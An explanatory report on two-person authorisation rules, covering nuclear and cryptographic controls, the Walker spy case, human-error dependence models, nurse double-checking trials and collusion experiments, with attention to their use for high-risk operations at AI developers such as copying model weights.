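# Two-person authorisation rules: how often they are followed, what audits find, and their use for high-risk AI operations

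## What a two-person rule requires and how it can fail

A two-person rule requires two authorised people for a sensitive act. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons and secret codes, banks to vaults and large payments, hospitals to dangerous drugs, and the US National Security Agency to its server rooms. The second person is there to notice if the first makes a mistake or acts dishonestly. It is hard to establish whether people follow these rules, partly because the people bound by a rule usually also record whether they followed it.

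*Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018), citing the journalist Eric Schlosser, explains that launching the Titan II, an American nuclear missile of the Cold War, required two keys to be turned together in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. One officer could not launch the missile alone, regardless of what anyone had written in the log. But the arrangement could not make the second officer think about the order before turning the key. It also applied only after an order had arrived. The US president can order a launch without a second person's agreement, according to an article on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

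Most two-person rules have no such engineering. They depend on people signing, watching or staying in the room, so an organisation can comply on paper without following the rule in practice.

Companies that develop AI now have the same problem. A trained AI model consists of a set of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Copying them is a high-risk AI operation, meaning an act at an AI developer that could cause serious harm if one person or AI agent did it alone and wrongly. A developer that wants two people to approve such acts needs to know how well older two-person rules have worked and how to tell whether a rule is working.

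### What the second person has to do

Versions of the rule differ mainly in what they require of the second person, and armed forces require the most. The US Air Force's standing instruction on nuclear safety, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever someone has access to a nuclear weapon or one of its critical components. Both must know the safety requirements of the task, have finished the training, and be certified by a programme that keeps assessing the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons. Each must also be able to detect a wrong act promptly and must step in to stop it. The guard who controls the door cannot count as the partner of someone inside, and two people with only interim certification cannot form a pair.

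Two-person integrity, the equivalent rule for cryptographic keys, relies less on judgement and more on hardware. The training text *Two-Person Integrity* requires two authorised people to stay together whenever anyone handles the keying material (the secret settings that encryption machines need). The container must have two combination locks, and nobody may ever hold both combinations, so the second person's main role is to open the other lock.

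With split keys, the two people don't need to watch each other, because each holds one key or half of a secret, and neither is enough alone. The Air Force stores some critical components behind two padlocks and makes sure that nobody can open both. Designers also divide the launch function between separate components, and handlers keep these apart so that even a two-person team never has access to the whole function. The Air Force calls this split-handling.

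In offices, the second person usually sees only a record of the act. A dual signature is a two-person rule whose evidence is two signatures or recorded approvals. Banks use a variant called maker-checker, in which one person enters a transaction and another approves it, perhaps hours later and in another building, so the checker can catch only problems that show on the screen. Separation of duties is the broader principle of giving successive steps of a process, such as ordering, receiving and paying for goods, to different people, so that nobody can easily both commit a fraud and hide it.

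The value of the check also depends on what the second person knows beforehand. In an independent check, the second person works without knowing the first person's answer, as when a second nurse calculates a dose from scratch. In a primed check, the first person has already shared information that may influence the second, for example by saying "it's five milligrams, can you sign?" Priming can increase what engineers call dependence, the extent to which the second person is more likely to fail when the first has failed. If both always make the same mistake, the second person adds almost no protection.

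### Where the rules came from

The nuclear rules grew out of worries in the 1950s that one person could set off a weapon. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a memorandum for the RAND think tank, proposed putting locks on the weapons. In a later recollection, reprinted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, Iklé wrote that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon, and that his study had recommended two people at all critical controls as well as coded locks.

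In May 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, a retired Navy communications specialist, along with his son, his brother and a friend, Jerry Whitworth. Walker had been selling cryptographic material to the Soviets since at least 1967, according to *Ultra and the Walker Case*, a CIA article. In a thesis abstract reproduced in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, Major Laura Heath asked why the system was "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone". Part of the answer is that the Navy trusted so many people. Navy Secretary John Lehman said at a press conference that June that nearly 900,000 of the Navy department's million people held security clearances.

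*US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that Lehman's countermeasures included an order to strictly enforce an existing rule that two people be present when anyone destroyed secret documents. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered a 10 per cent cut in clearances and set up a review panel, according to Wilson and Marcus in *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached*. In November, he ordered restrictions on cryptographic material, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported.

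Two-person control of keys probably began, in its general form, with the Walker case, but the evidence is thin. The most direct testimony is a comment on Schneier's blog (2005) from a former serviceman who had dealt with the aftermath. He recalled that cryptographic materials came under two-person control after the arrest and that this became a scheduling nightmare. *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), the report of the official Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, contains no such recommendation. The commission, whose members included Iklé, by then under secretary of defense for policy, called for a special programme for people with access to cryptographic material. This would revive one that the Pentagon had dropped in 1975 because the paperwork seemed to outweigh the benefits. The commission also listed having two people at the copying machine as one of several possible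 controls on reproduction, and wanted a general policy, open to waivers, that nobody should work alone near Top Secret material. The arrests certainly set off a general tightening of security, but it is less certain that two-person control of keys was wholly new in 1985.

Bank practice is harder to trace to a founding decision. According to the article on Knowledge (XXG), many banks use some version of the rule for large sums and valuables. Maker-checker applies the same idea to ledger entries.

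### Honest mistakes and dishonest insiders

The Air Force wants its second person to catch incorrect acts and unauthorised procedures. The first check is meant to catch the errors of honest colleagues, and the second to stop, or at least expose, an insider who means harm. People often confuse these two purposes.

A two-person rule can work well against deliberate misuse by one person but badly against mistakes, or the reverse. Two padlocks on a safe will stop a lone thief even if both keyholders are inattentive, but two inattentive people would not catch a wrong drug dose. A nurse who recalculates a dose may catch a colleague's arithmetic error, but she offers little protection against a colleague who steals from the cupboard afterwards.

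A compliance rate that is acceptable for guarding against honest mistakes may be poor protection against theft, because an insider can wait for a lapse. Suppose that people follow a two-person rule 99 times in 100 and that their lapses fall at random. A second person then gets a chance to catch 99 per cent of honest mistakes. But the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, over 100 occasions, and about 95 per cent over 300. These figures are upper limits on the insider's chance of an opportunity, since the insider must also recognise the lapse and be the person left alone.

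A two-person rule can also fail if both people share a misunderstanding or conspire. Walker and Whitworth were both Navy communications specialists with access to cryptographic material, so a duty roster could in principle have paired two members of the same ring. Split-handling and reliability checks address this risk in a way that merely requiring two people does not.

There is also much more evidence about honest errors than about betrayals. Honest errors are common enough to count, and researchers can plant some to see how many the second person finds. Betrayals are rare, and the people who commit them try to hide them, so years without a known loss are weak evidence that controls work. Walker's ring operated from 1967 to 1985, and for most of that time the Navy could have claimed a clean record. The 1985 commission thought disaffected insiders were few for the size of the defence community,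 but added that one person with enough access could do incalculable harm.

### Four kinds of gap

A two-person rule can fall short in four ways:

1. **The second person is missing.** A clerk burns a secret file with no witness, and the witness line on the form stays blank.
2. **The second person is there but does not check.** This is nominal compliance: a manager approves a batch of payments without opening any of them.
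3. **Someone makes an exception and records it.** An engineer uses break-glass access, a deliberate emergency route that lets one person act alone and should leave a record, and a supervisor reviews the entry the next morning.
4. **Someone makes an exception and does not record it, or records it as compliance.** A technician works alone in a room that requires two people, and the log has two names in it, or none.

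These types of failure overlap. The first two concern what people did and the last two concern what they wrote down, so when the second person is missing, the record can later contain a false pair of signatures.

A recorded exception is not necessarily a breach. The Air Force allows departures from its rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, and requires a report to the weapons safety office afterwards. It specifies that exercises do not count as emergencies, presumably because they could otherwise be used as an excuse to break the rule.

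Whether the second person counts as missing depends on the definition. The Air Force counts a violation only if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, meaning they had enough time and were physically close enough. If three people are working in a restricted zone and one goes into a lavatory that gives no access to the weapon, nobody has broken the rule. Two-person integrity for keys requires two people to be present at all times. Two inspectors applying these different standards to the same shift could correctly report different numbers of violations.

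Official findings do not always make clear how a two-person rule failed. In 1985 Pentagon policy required two witnesses to sign a certificate whenever anyone destroyed a Top Secret document. The commission reported that "these requirements are not adhered to or enforced in many DoD components", but gave no rate, and it is unclear whether certificates were missing or people had signed for burnings they never watched. Missing certificates would suggest carelessness, while false signatures would make the files unreliable as evidence. The commission also observed that staff often violated security regulations and that usually only the serious cases were reported, so the Pentagon's own count of violations would have been too low.

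The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A firm makes 1,000 large payments in a year, all of which need a second approval. In 900 of them, the second person checks the payment before approving it. In 60, the second person approves without looking. In the other 40, one person acts alone. Of these, 15 are emergencies that the person logs, 10 have the second approval left blank, and 15 appear in the register with two approvals.

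| Question | Payments that count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the register show two approvals, or a logged exception? | 990 | 99% |
| Does the register show two approvals? | 975 | 97.5% |
| Did two people take part? | 960 | 96% |
| Did the second person check? | 900 | 90% |

All four are fair answers to "how often do people follow the rule?", but the failure rate is 1 per cent by the first and 10 per cent by the last. If some payments never reached the register, even the total of 1,000 would be wrong.

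### What each kind of evidence can reveal

An observer in the room can count how often the second person is missing and, with some skill, spot nominal compliance, where the second person signs without reading the label. Researchers have done most of this work on hospital wards. People tend to behave better when watched, though, and a few weeks of ordinary work include few emergencies, so observers seldom see rare exceptions. To find false entries, an observer has to compare notes with the official record afterwards.

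Auditors mostly sample records, so they can find missing signatures, count logged exceptions and check whether anyone reviewed them. Without a second source for comparison, they cannot tell whether a signature was careful, careless or false. Some acts leave no record to sample. Heath concluded that the Navy's auditing methods could not, even in theory, have detected illicit copying. After someone photographs a key list, the list is still in the safe at the next inventory. Model weights can also be copied without the original going missing.

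A machine record is a log that a door, database or network makes automatically, so the people bound by the rule do not write it. Comparing it with a signed log is the obvious way to look for unrecorded exceptions. If the signed log has two names but the door opened for one badge, somebody has to explain the difference. A machine record is poor evidence of whether people paid attention, although timing sometimes helps, since an approval two seconds after the request leaves little time for reading. It also covers only connected doors and systems, and it is stronger evidence that two accounts took part than that two people did.

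Investigators who arrive after a failure, as they have with American missile crews, can in principle examine all four gaps. They can compel testimony, recover files and ask each of two signatories separately what the other did. But because they start from a known failure, they may establish beyond doubt that nobody checked that day, yet they can usually only guess how often nobody checked on days when nothing went wrong.

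## How much a second person adds: models and controlled experiments

A second person helps most when the two people's mistakes are unrelated. If they miss errors independently, the chance that both miss a given error is the product of their individual chances, so two people who each miss one error in 100 would together miss one in 10,000. Hospitals adopted double-checking on roughly this reasoning. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the principle of redundancy from engineers, and adds that nobody tested in clinical settings whether double-checking reduced errors.

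Specialists in human error were more doubtful. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out a method for estimating how often nuclear plant staff make errors. Researchers at Sandia, the American weapons laboratory where the two worked, had first applied it to nuclear weapons. If a worker and an equally reliable checker made errors independently, the chance of an uncaught error would be the square of one person's error rate, but Swain and Guttmann called such independence "most unusual".

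Their simplest illustration involves only one person. An operator has to reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance and forgets each valve one time in 100. If the two lapses were independent, both valves would stay shut one time in 10,000, but if an operator who forgets one valve always forgets the other, both stay shut one time in 100.

### Five levels of dependence

Swain and Guttmann placed three levels between zero and complete dependence, and gave each a formula for the chance that the second action fails once the first has failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas from the final 1983 edition of the handbook for THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The table applies these formulas to two people who each miss one error in 100 when they work alone.

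| Dependence | Chance that the second person misses an error the first has missed | The same, when N = 0.01 | Errors that both miss, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0595 | about 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | about 15 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The formula for each of the three middle levels is a weighted average of N, the second person's ordinary miss rate, and 1, which stands for certain failure. The weight on certain failure is 1/20 at low dependence, 1/7 at moderate dependence and 1/2 at high dependence. Even a very careful second person can therefore cut the number of missed errors by at most a factor of 20 at low dependence, 7 at moderate dependence and 2 at high dependence.

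Better training for the second person therefore achieves almost nothing when dependence is high. Swain and Guttmann worked through an example of two highly dependent tasks with failure rates of 0.01 and 0.001. Both tasks fail about five times in 1,000 if the less reliable one comes first, but only about five times in 10,000 if the more reliable one does. Applied to people, this means that an organisation should put its better checker first. It also shows a weakness in the formulas, because the chance that two people both miss an error in the same document shouldn't depend on who looks first.

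A third person also helps less than one might hope. If each person's judgement depends heavily on the previous person's, two people miss about 50 errors in 10,000 and three miss about 25, whereas three independent people would miss one in a million. In 2020 three people at Citibank approved a payment that all of them had misunderstood.

The numbers in the formulas came from judgement. Swain and Guttmann first tried a logarithmic scale, but thought the joint failure rates it gave were unrealistically low. They also rejected an earlier version that set the three middle levels at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way to certain failure, because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large. They settled on roughly 5, 15 and 50 per cent because these gave believable answers for nuclear plants, and hoped that others would "verify our speculations". Their chapter is mainly about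 successive tasks by one person, and they extended it to people who check each other.

Yang and Park, who report that engineers have used the formulas unchanged for over four decades, tried to estimate the weights from records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they measured how often the second action failed after the first had failed, and compared that rate with an assumed basic failure rate of one in 1,000. The weights ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, all above the handbook's figure for moderate dependence. But each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two joint failures. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have scored zero, so the list probably overstates dependence. The same student also performed both actions, so the figures give little direct evidence about the effect of a second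 person.

Choosing the level also takes judgement. Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to assume more dependence when two actions are close together in time and place, or when two people have similar status, training and responsibilities, and to choose the higher level if in doubt. Their example was someone checking their own tax return. Adding up a column of figures again in the same direction is highly dependent on the first attempt. Adding it in the opposite direction is less so, although the person may still misread a 3 as an 8 both times. After 24 hours the person will have forgotten the sums, so a second attempt at the arithmetic is practically independent, but someone who misread an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it again the next day.

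The last case matters most for a two-person rule. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), written for users of a simpler method based on the handbook, argues that dependence between larger failures comes from a persistent misunderstanding of the situation. A slip of the hand doesn't make a later failure more likely, because the operator still understands what is going on. An operator who has misunderstood the situation will probably get later actions wrong too. Replacing the crew or waiting several hours doesn't always help, since a whole organisation can share the misunderstanding. New information that makes someone reconsider does help, whatever its source.

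Whaley and Kelly thought that dependence between whole failures was the exception and that an analyst should have to justify assuming it, while Swain and Guttmann thought that independence was rare. The disagreement is partly about scale. Whaley and Kelly had in mind separate events in an accident, each made up of many tasks, with chances for people to learn something between events. Two people approving the same form are much closer to the button-pressing and valve-turning that Swain and Guttmann studied, and the second approver often receives no information that the first did not have.

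Swain and Guttmann's calibration example shows how much such information can help. A technician sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to adjust three instruments. They estimated that one technician in ten would adjust all three without becoming suspicious if the mistake called for only small adjustments, and one in 1,000 if it called for large ones. These estimates are guesses too, but they suggest that a second person will catch strange-looking errors far more often than plausible ones.

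### Nurses who checked in pairs

Westbrook led the most direct test of how much a second person adds, a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour simulations, a pair of nurses gave sets of medicines that contained deliberate errors. In one condition a single nurse checked each dose, and in the other both nurses checked it independently. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions and the sets of medicines. The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect an error.

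Nurses detected 66.3 per cent of errors with single checks and 77.7 per cent with independent double checks, a relative improvement of about 17 per cent. After adjustment for other differences, the estimated relative improvement was 11 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 21 per cent). The second nurse probably helped, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

The results differed greatly with nurses' experience. Nurses with at least five years' experience detected 63.2 per cent of errors alone and 82.5 per cent with independent double checks. Less experienced nurses detected 73.0 per cent alone, more than their senior colleagues, and 67.0 per cent with double checks, but the difference between those two rates was not significant. Westbrook's preferred explanation for the pairs' disappointing results is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard at a shared task.

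The researchers measured loafing by comparing nurses' performance as single checkers with their performance as the first of two checkers. Nurses early in their careers detected 26 per cent more errors when they were the only checker. Westbrook writes that nurses overall "were 10% less likely to detect deliberately planted errors when working in pairs". The 10% refers to what each nurse caught individually, and the two nurses together still caught more errors on average than one nurse alone.

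The trial allows a rough test of the dependence formulas, which neither Westbrook's team nor Swain and Guttmann attempted. If a single nurse misses 33.7 per cent of errors, two independent nurses should both miss 11.4 per cent (0.337 × 0.337), so the pair should detect 88.6 per cent. The high-dependence formula predicts 77.5 per cent, and the pairs in the trial detected 77.7 per cent.

| Nurses | Single check (observed) | Independent double check (observed) | Calculated, if fully independent | Calculated, if highly dependent |
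|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 77.5% |
| At least five years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 74.8% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% | 82.9% |

Full independence looks implausible even after allowing for chance. At the lower end of the confidence interval for single checks, a nurse detects 60.9 per cent of errors, so independent pairs would detect 84.7 per cent, which is above the upper end of the interval for double checks (81.9 per cent). The close match with high dependence is partly coincidence. The experienced nurses' results were closer to moderate dependence, for which the formula predicts 83.1 per cent. For the less experienced nurses, no level of dependence fits, because pairs detected a smaller share of errors than single nurses, and even complete dependence predicts an equal share.

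Loss of effort explains some of the shortfall. If each nurse in a pair were 10 per cent less likely to detect an error than when alone, each would detect about 60 per cent of errors, and two independent nurses would together detect about 84 per cent. This would account for a little under half of the gap between 88.6 and 77.7 per cent.

The rest could arise because some errors were presumably harder to spot than others. Suppose each nurse has an 80 per cent chance of missing each error in the hardest third and a 10 per cent chance of missing each of the others. Each nurse would then miss about a third of all errors, and two nurses working independently would detect about 78 per cent, which is again almost exactly what the trial found. Overall detection rates therefore cannot show whether the cause is hard errors or dependence between the nurses. A hospital can stop nurses influencing each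 other by separating them, but that won't help with errors that are simply hard to see. For those, the second person needs a different method or different information, such as a barcode scanner.

Independent double checks added about five minutes to each set of medicines, with a confidence interval from about two to eight minutes. Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double checks as a general rule, and she has formed a coalition of hospitals and policymakers to achieve this. Her trial's results for independent checks are less negative than her conclusion might suggest, since pairs missed about a third fewer errors than single nurses. Whether this is worth five minutes depends on how dangerous the missed errors are and whether nurses can do the checks at all. Nurses in the trial overwhelmingly told the researchers that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward,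 and nurses in an earlier study by Westbrook's team made them for only about 1 per cent of doses.

An earlier trial found more benefit from a second nurse. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, randomised 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks in a simulation with deliberate errors. Double checks raised detection, but many errors still went unnoticed. The errors included a wrong vial, which is relatively easy to notice, and an error in a more complicated, weight-based dose. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* treats double checks as better at detecting both, but a NursingCenter research summary (2019) notes that the difference for the weight-based dose was not statistically significant. With so few pairs, the trial could easily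 have missed a real benefit for the dose error or exaggerated the benefit for the wrong vial.

Both trials put people in conditions that favour checking. Westbrook's trial had 640 errors in 1,160 doses, roughly one in every second dose, so nurses would soon have learnt to watch for them. Real errors are much rarer. Swain and Guttmann noted that control-room operators scan their displays most actively at the start of a shift, and that their chance of noticing something wrong then falls quickly and levels off at a low value. A ward nurse or a bank clerk checking the two-hundredth correct item in a row is in much the same position. Simulations are good for comparing ways of checking under the same conditions, but much worse at predicting how many errors each would catch at work.

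Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed the wider research on nurses and concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether double checks reduced errors. They found 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three showed a significant association between double-checking and fewer errors, another showed none, and the third measured only how often nurses carried out the check. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

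### Partners who cheat together

All these experiments assume that both people are trying to find the error. To prevent theft or bribery, the second person must also refuse to join in. Economists and psychologists have tested this with games played for money, and in several, pairs behaved worse than individuals.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested a two-person rule, often called the "four-eyes principle" in business and government, using a standard corruption game. In this game, one player can pay another, who plays a public official, for a favourable decision. Officials who had to decide in pairs were more corrupt than officials who decided alone. Schikora also analysed the messages that partners exchanged before deciding, and found that arguments about profit dominated the discussion and drove out arguments about other people's interests.

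Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, designed a game in which nobody could be caught lying. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw the report, rolled in private and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each player received that many euros, and otherwise they got nothing. Honest players would report matching numbers in about one round in six. Pairs did so almost five times as often, and 48 per cent more often than people who made both rolls alone. When a lie benefited only the other player, matching reports were about half as common as when both players gained. Weisel and Shalvi attributed the lying to the shared reward, which made it a way of cooperating.

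*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis, Soraperra and colleagues, 2021) pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in 21 such tasks. Groups lied more when the stakes were higher and when no third party suffered. People also lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as the task went on. That increase is a reason to change partners often rather than keep permanent pairs, although the evidence comes from laboratory sessions, not years of shared night shifts.

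These experiments do not show that two-person rules generally encourage fraud. Schikora's officials made a joint decision after talking to each other, and both players in Weisel and Shalvi's game profited from a lie, whereas a second approver at a bank usually earns nothing from a false payment and may lose a job over it. The participants were often students playing for small sums. Nobody had vetted them, and they faced neither dismissal nor prison. Leib and colleagues also found more dishonesty in laboratories than in field studies, and less when a third party was harmed, which suggests that the games overstate how readily colleagues would collude in a serious crime. But the games do undermine the assumption that an honest partner makes a dishonest person behave. A dishonest partner could also make an honest person dishonest, and a shared gain made this worse.

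A two-person rule creates a further problem if it requires an organisation to give more people access. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that additional guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. He gave three reasons. Each extra guard is another potential insider threat, and one insider may be able to disable the other defences. People who know that others are on duty may shirk. And managers who feel better protected may take more risks, which cancels out the added safety.

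An invented example shows how the extra insiders a two-person rule requires can outweigh its benefit. Suppose one person in 1,000 would steal from a restricted room if they had the opportunity. If ten people are authorised to enter alone, the chance that at least one is a thief is about 1 per cent. Suppose a two-person rule means authorising 20 people, which raises that chance to about 2 per cent. If people always follow the rule and the thief finds no accomplice, theft is impossible. If they follow it 99 times in 100, the chance of a lapse over 100 occasions is 63 per cent, as in the earlier example, and the overall risk of theft is about 1.3 per cent, slightly higher than without the rule. Over 300 occasions, the risk is about 1.9 per cent, nearly double that without the rule.

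Like the earlier figures, these are upper limits, and the organisation could avoid the problem by pairing up the ten people it already trusts. Still, organisations can easily overlook the risk Sagan identifies. When the rule relies on people staying together, each additional person may one day be in the room without a partner, whereas an additional holder of a split key adds little risk because they cannot act alone.

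### What makes checking worth the effort

Sagan's shirking guards and Westbrook's loafing nurses have something in common. Checking costs effort, and the person who skips it seldom suffers for it. Economists would put this as a simple condition. A person who cares only about the personal consequences will check when

chance of detection × penalty > effort saved by skipping the check.

Approvers who sign without checking tend to have a very low chance of being caught. Suppose a proper check of a payment takes ten minutes, one payment in 1,000 contains a mistake, and the firm traces half of the missed mistakes to the approver. A skipped check then leads to trouble one time in 2,000. For checking to be worthwhile to the approver, the penalty would have to feel worse than doing 2,000 ten-minute checks, which is about 333 hours or two months of full-time work, so a mild reprimand is unlikely to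 be enough.

If the firm puts a deliberate mistake into one payment in 100 and always notices when someone approves it, detection becomes 20 times more likely. The penalty then only has to outweigh 100 times ten minutes, or about two working days, so the firm does not need more severe punishments.

The condition also helps explain why people might try less hard in pairs. If the second checker finds two-thirds of the mistakes the first misses, and quietly corrects them, then only a third of the first checker's lapses can cause trouble. The penalty for the first checker would have to be three times as large to have the same effect. Recording the second checker's corrections would reverse this, since each one would reveal a mistake by the first. This explanation assumes that people calculate how much effort to make. Westbrook describes loafing as something people do without noticing, in which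 case records and penalties would help less.

For deliberate theft, the condition works differently, because the thief has to share the proceeds. Suppose a theft brings in $100,000, the penalty is equivalent to losing $500,000, and the chance of detection is 10 per cent. A lone thief gains $100,000 against an expected penalty of $50,000. If the theft needs two people who split the money, each gains only $50,000 against the same expected penalty, and the thief must also risk approaching a colleague who may report the offer, so the theft is no longer profitable. With $1 million at stake, each partner would gain $500,000 against the same expected penalty. Even with a one in five chance that the colleague would report the offer, the attempt would be profitable on average. So a two-person rule that deters small thefts may not deter large ones, unless the penalty or the chance of detection grows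 with the value of what the rule protects.

Most people do not decide purely by weighing the gain against the risk of being caught. In Weisel and Shalvi's game the chance of detection was zero, so people who decided that way would have reported matching numbers in every round. Even pairs did not always do so, and people who rolled alone did so in only a little over half of their rounds.

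## Direct observation on hospital wards

Hospitals offer the best direct evidence of how people follow a two-person rule at work, and they are much easier to study than a missile silo would be. They have written rules for dangerous drugs and blood, which nurses apply thousands of times a week. An observer with a nursing background can stand beside the staff and understand what they are doing. Researchers can also tell whether a check worked by comparing what the patient received with what the doctor prescribed.

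### A children's hospital in Sydney

The most informative study is by Westbrook's team, who observed nurses at a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney in 2016 and published the results in 2020. Hospital policy required two nurses to check most doses independently, without sharing details before or during the check. It set out each nurse's role step by step and in a flow chart.

Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications trained for eight weeks, partly on the wards so that the nurses could get used to them. Over the next 22 weeks they shadowed 298 nurses, more than 95 per cent of the staff on nine wards, who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded each drug, the amount and the type of check, without seeing the patient's chart. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared these records with the charts and counted the errors, so that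 the observers' opinion of a check would not affect the count.

The observers classed a check as independent only if both nurses did every visible step separately. They classed it as primed if one nurse gave the other information at any step. The hospital's rule applied to 3,563 of the doses.

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
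| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The compliance rate on these wards is therefore 93.5 per cent if two nurses only have to complete a check, and 1 per cent if the check must also be independent, as the hospital's written policy required. The 1 per cent figure depends on a strict definition, which counted a whole check as primed after a single remark at one step. The team did not measure how much priming took place, so some of the 3,296 primed checks may have been nearly independent.

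The nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they double-checked as required, and 71 when they did not. These rates are high because any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing, counted as an error. After adjustment for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Errors were not significantly less severe with a double check either.

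The study found no detectable benefit from primed checks but left open whether independent checks work. It recorded only 36 independent checks, too few to assess separately, so the team pooled them with the primed checks and compared the total with the 231 doses that got an incomplete check or none. Some errors may also have been outside the second nurse's task. For example, the reviewer counted wrong infusion rates as errors, but the hospital did not name the rate among the items it told the second nurse to verify.

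Double-checking was associated with fewer errors among the other 1,577 doses, for which it was optional. These were mostly lower-risk medicines such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, and nurses chose to double-check 416 of them. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 37 without. The adjusted odds of an error were 29 per cent lower with a check (confidence interval 5 to 46 per cent), and the errors were less severe. Most of the difference in error rates came from wrong doses. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so any benefit came almost entirely from primed checks.

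Checks may work better when a nurse asks for them, because a nurse who is unsure about a calculation gives her colleague something specific to look for. Nurses with less than two years' experience were indeed more likely to ask. But nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking, and careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes. The statistical adjustment could not account for how careful or doubtful a nurse was. If nurses mainly sought help with the hardest doses, the comparison might even understate the benefit.

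The difference between required and optional checks could also be due to chance. The two confidence intervals overlap heavily, and a rough calculation from them suggests the estimates differ by only about one standard error. The study gives some reason to trust nurses' judgement about when to ask for help, but it doesn't establish that making a check compulsory makes it ineffective.

The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and 69 per cent of them required a double check. The rule therefore took up about 133 hours of nursing time a day and cost about A$2.7 million a year. These figures exclude the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague. In her 2026 article, Westbrook cites the same study for a figure of about 300 hours a day at a hospital giving more than 3,000 doses a day. At 6.4 minutes a check, that would mean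 double-checking more than 90 per cent of all doses, including those for which the check is optional, so the lower figure is safer to use.

### Other wards and other steps

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review by Koyama and colleagues, reports that nurses followed the double-checking policy for between 52 and 97 per cent of doses, depending on the study. The Sydney wards would have been near the top of this range. Few of the reviewed studies separated independent from primed checks, so a hospital at 97 per cent may have checked no better than one at 52 per cent.

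Compliance also varies between steps of the same task. *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration* (Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy, 2014) found that nurses at a British children's hospital independently double-checked the dose calculation only 30 per cent of the time. An American government website wrongly gives that figure as the rate for drug administrations as a whole. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the study's other results. Nurses double-checked the labels on flush syringes (used to rinse a drip line) 67 per cent of the time, the speed of injections into a vein 71 per cent, and the giving of the drug to the patient 83 per cent. The rate was above 90 per cent for the remaining 11 steps.

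The low rate for calculations matters more than an average across 15 steps would suggest, because independent checking should help most with arithmetic slips. Calculation is also the step that takes the most effort to repeat.

Zhao and colleagues describe an Australian study of 12 newly qualified nurses, who double-checked designated drugs 97 per cent of the time while preparing them but 80 per cent of the time beside the patient. The rate was lower at the bedside because colleagues were already in the medication room during preparation, but nurses had to ask one of them to walk over for a bedside check.

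### Checks before a blood transfusion

Blood transfusions give a second line of evidence. The wrong blood can kill, and the bedside check is the last chance to notice a mix-up. Two staff members used to do this check together, with one reading the label aloud while the other followed on another document. In 2011, Australian and New Zealand guidelines asked hospitals to consider independent checks, and since 2018 they have required each of two staff members to complete every step alone.

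Auditors at 71 health services in four Australian states and territories watched 778 transfusions in March and April 2025 for the Victorian Department of Health's *Positive patient identification and pretransfusion checking procedure audit report 2025* (2025). The table gives their findings for the steps that identify the patient. The first three rows leave out patients who could not answer.

| Step | Both staff did it independently | One did it, or both did it together | Nobody did it |
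|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the patient's full name | 39% | 57% | 5% |
| Ask the patient to spell it | 22% | 21% | 57% |
| Ask the date of birth | 38% | 55% | 6% |
| Compare with the identity band | 43% | 54% | 3% |
| Compare with the prescription | 48% | 50% | 2% |

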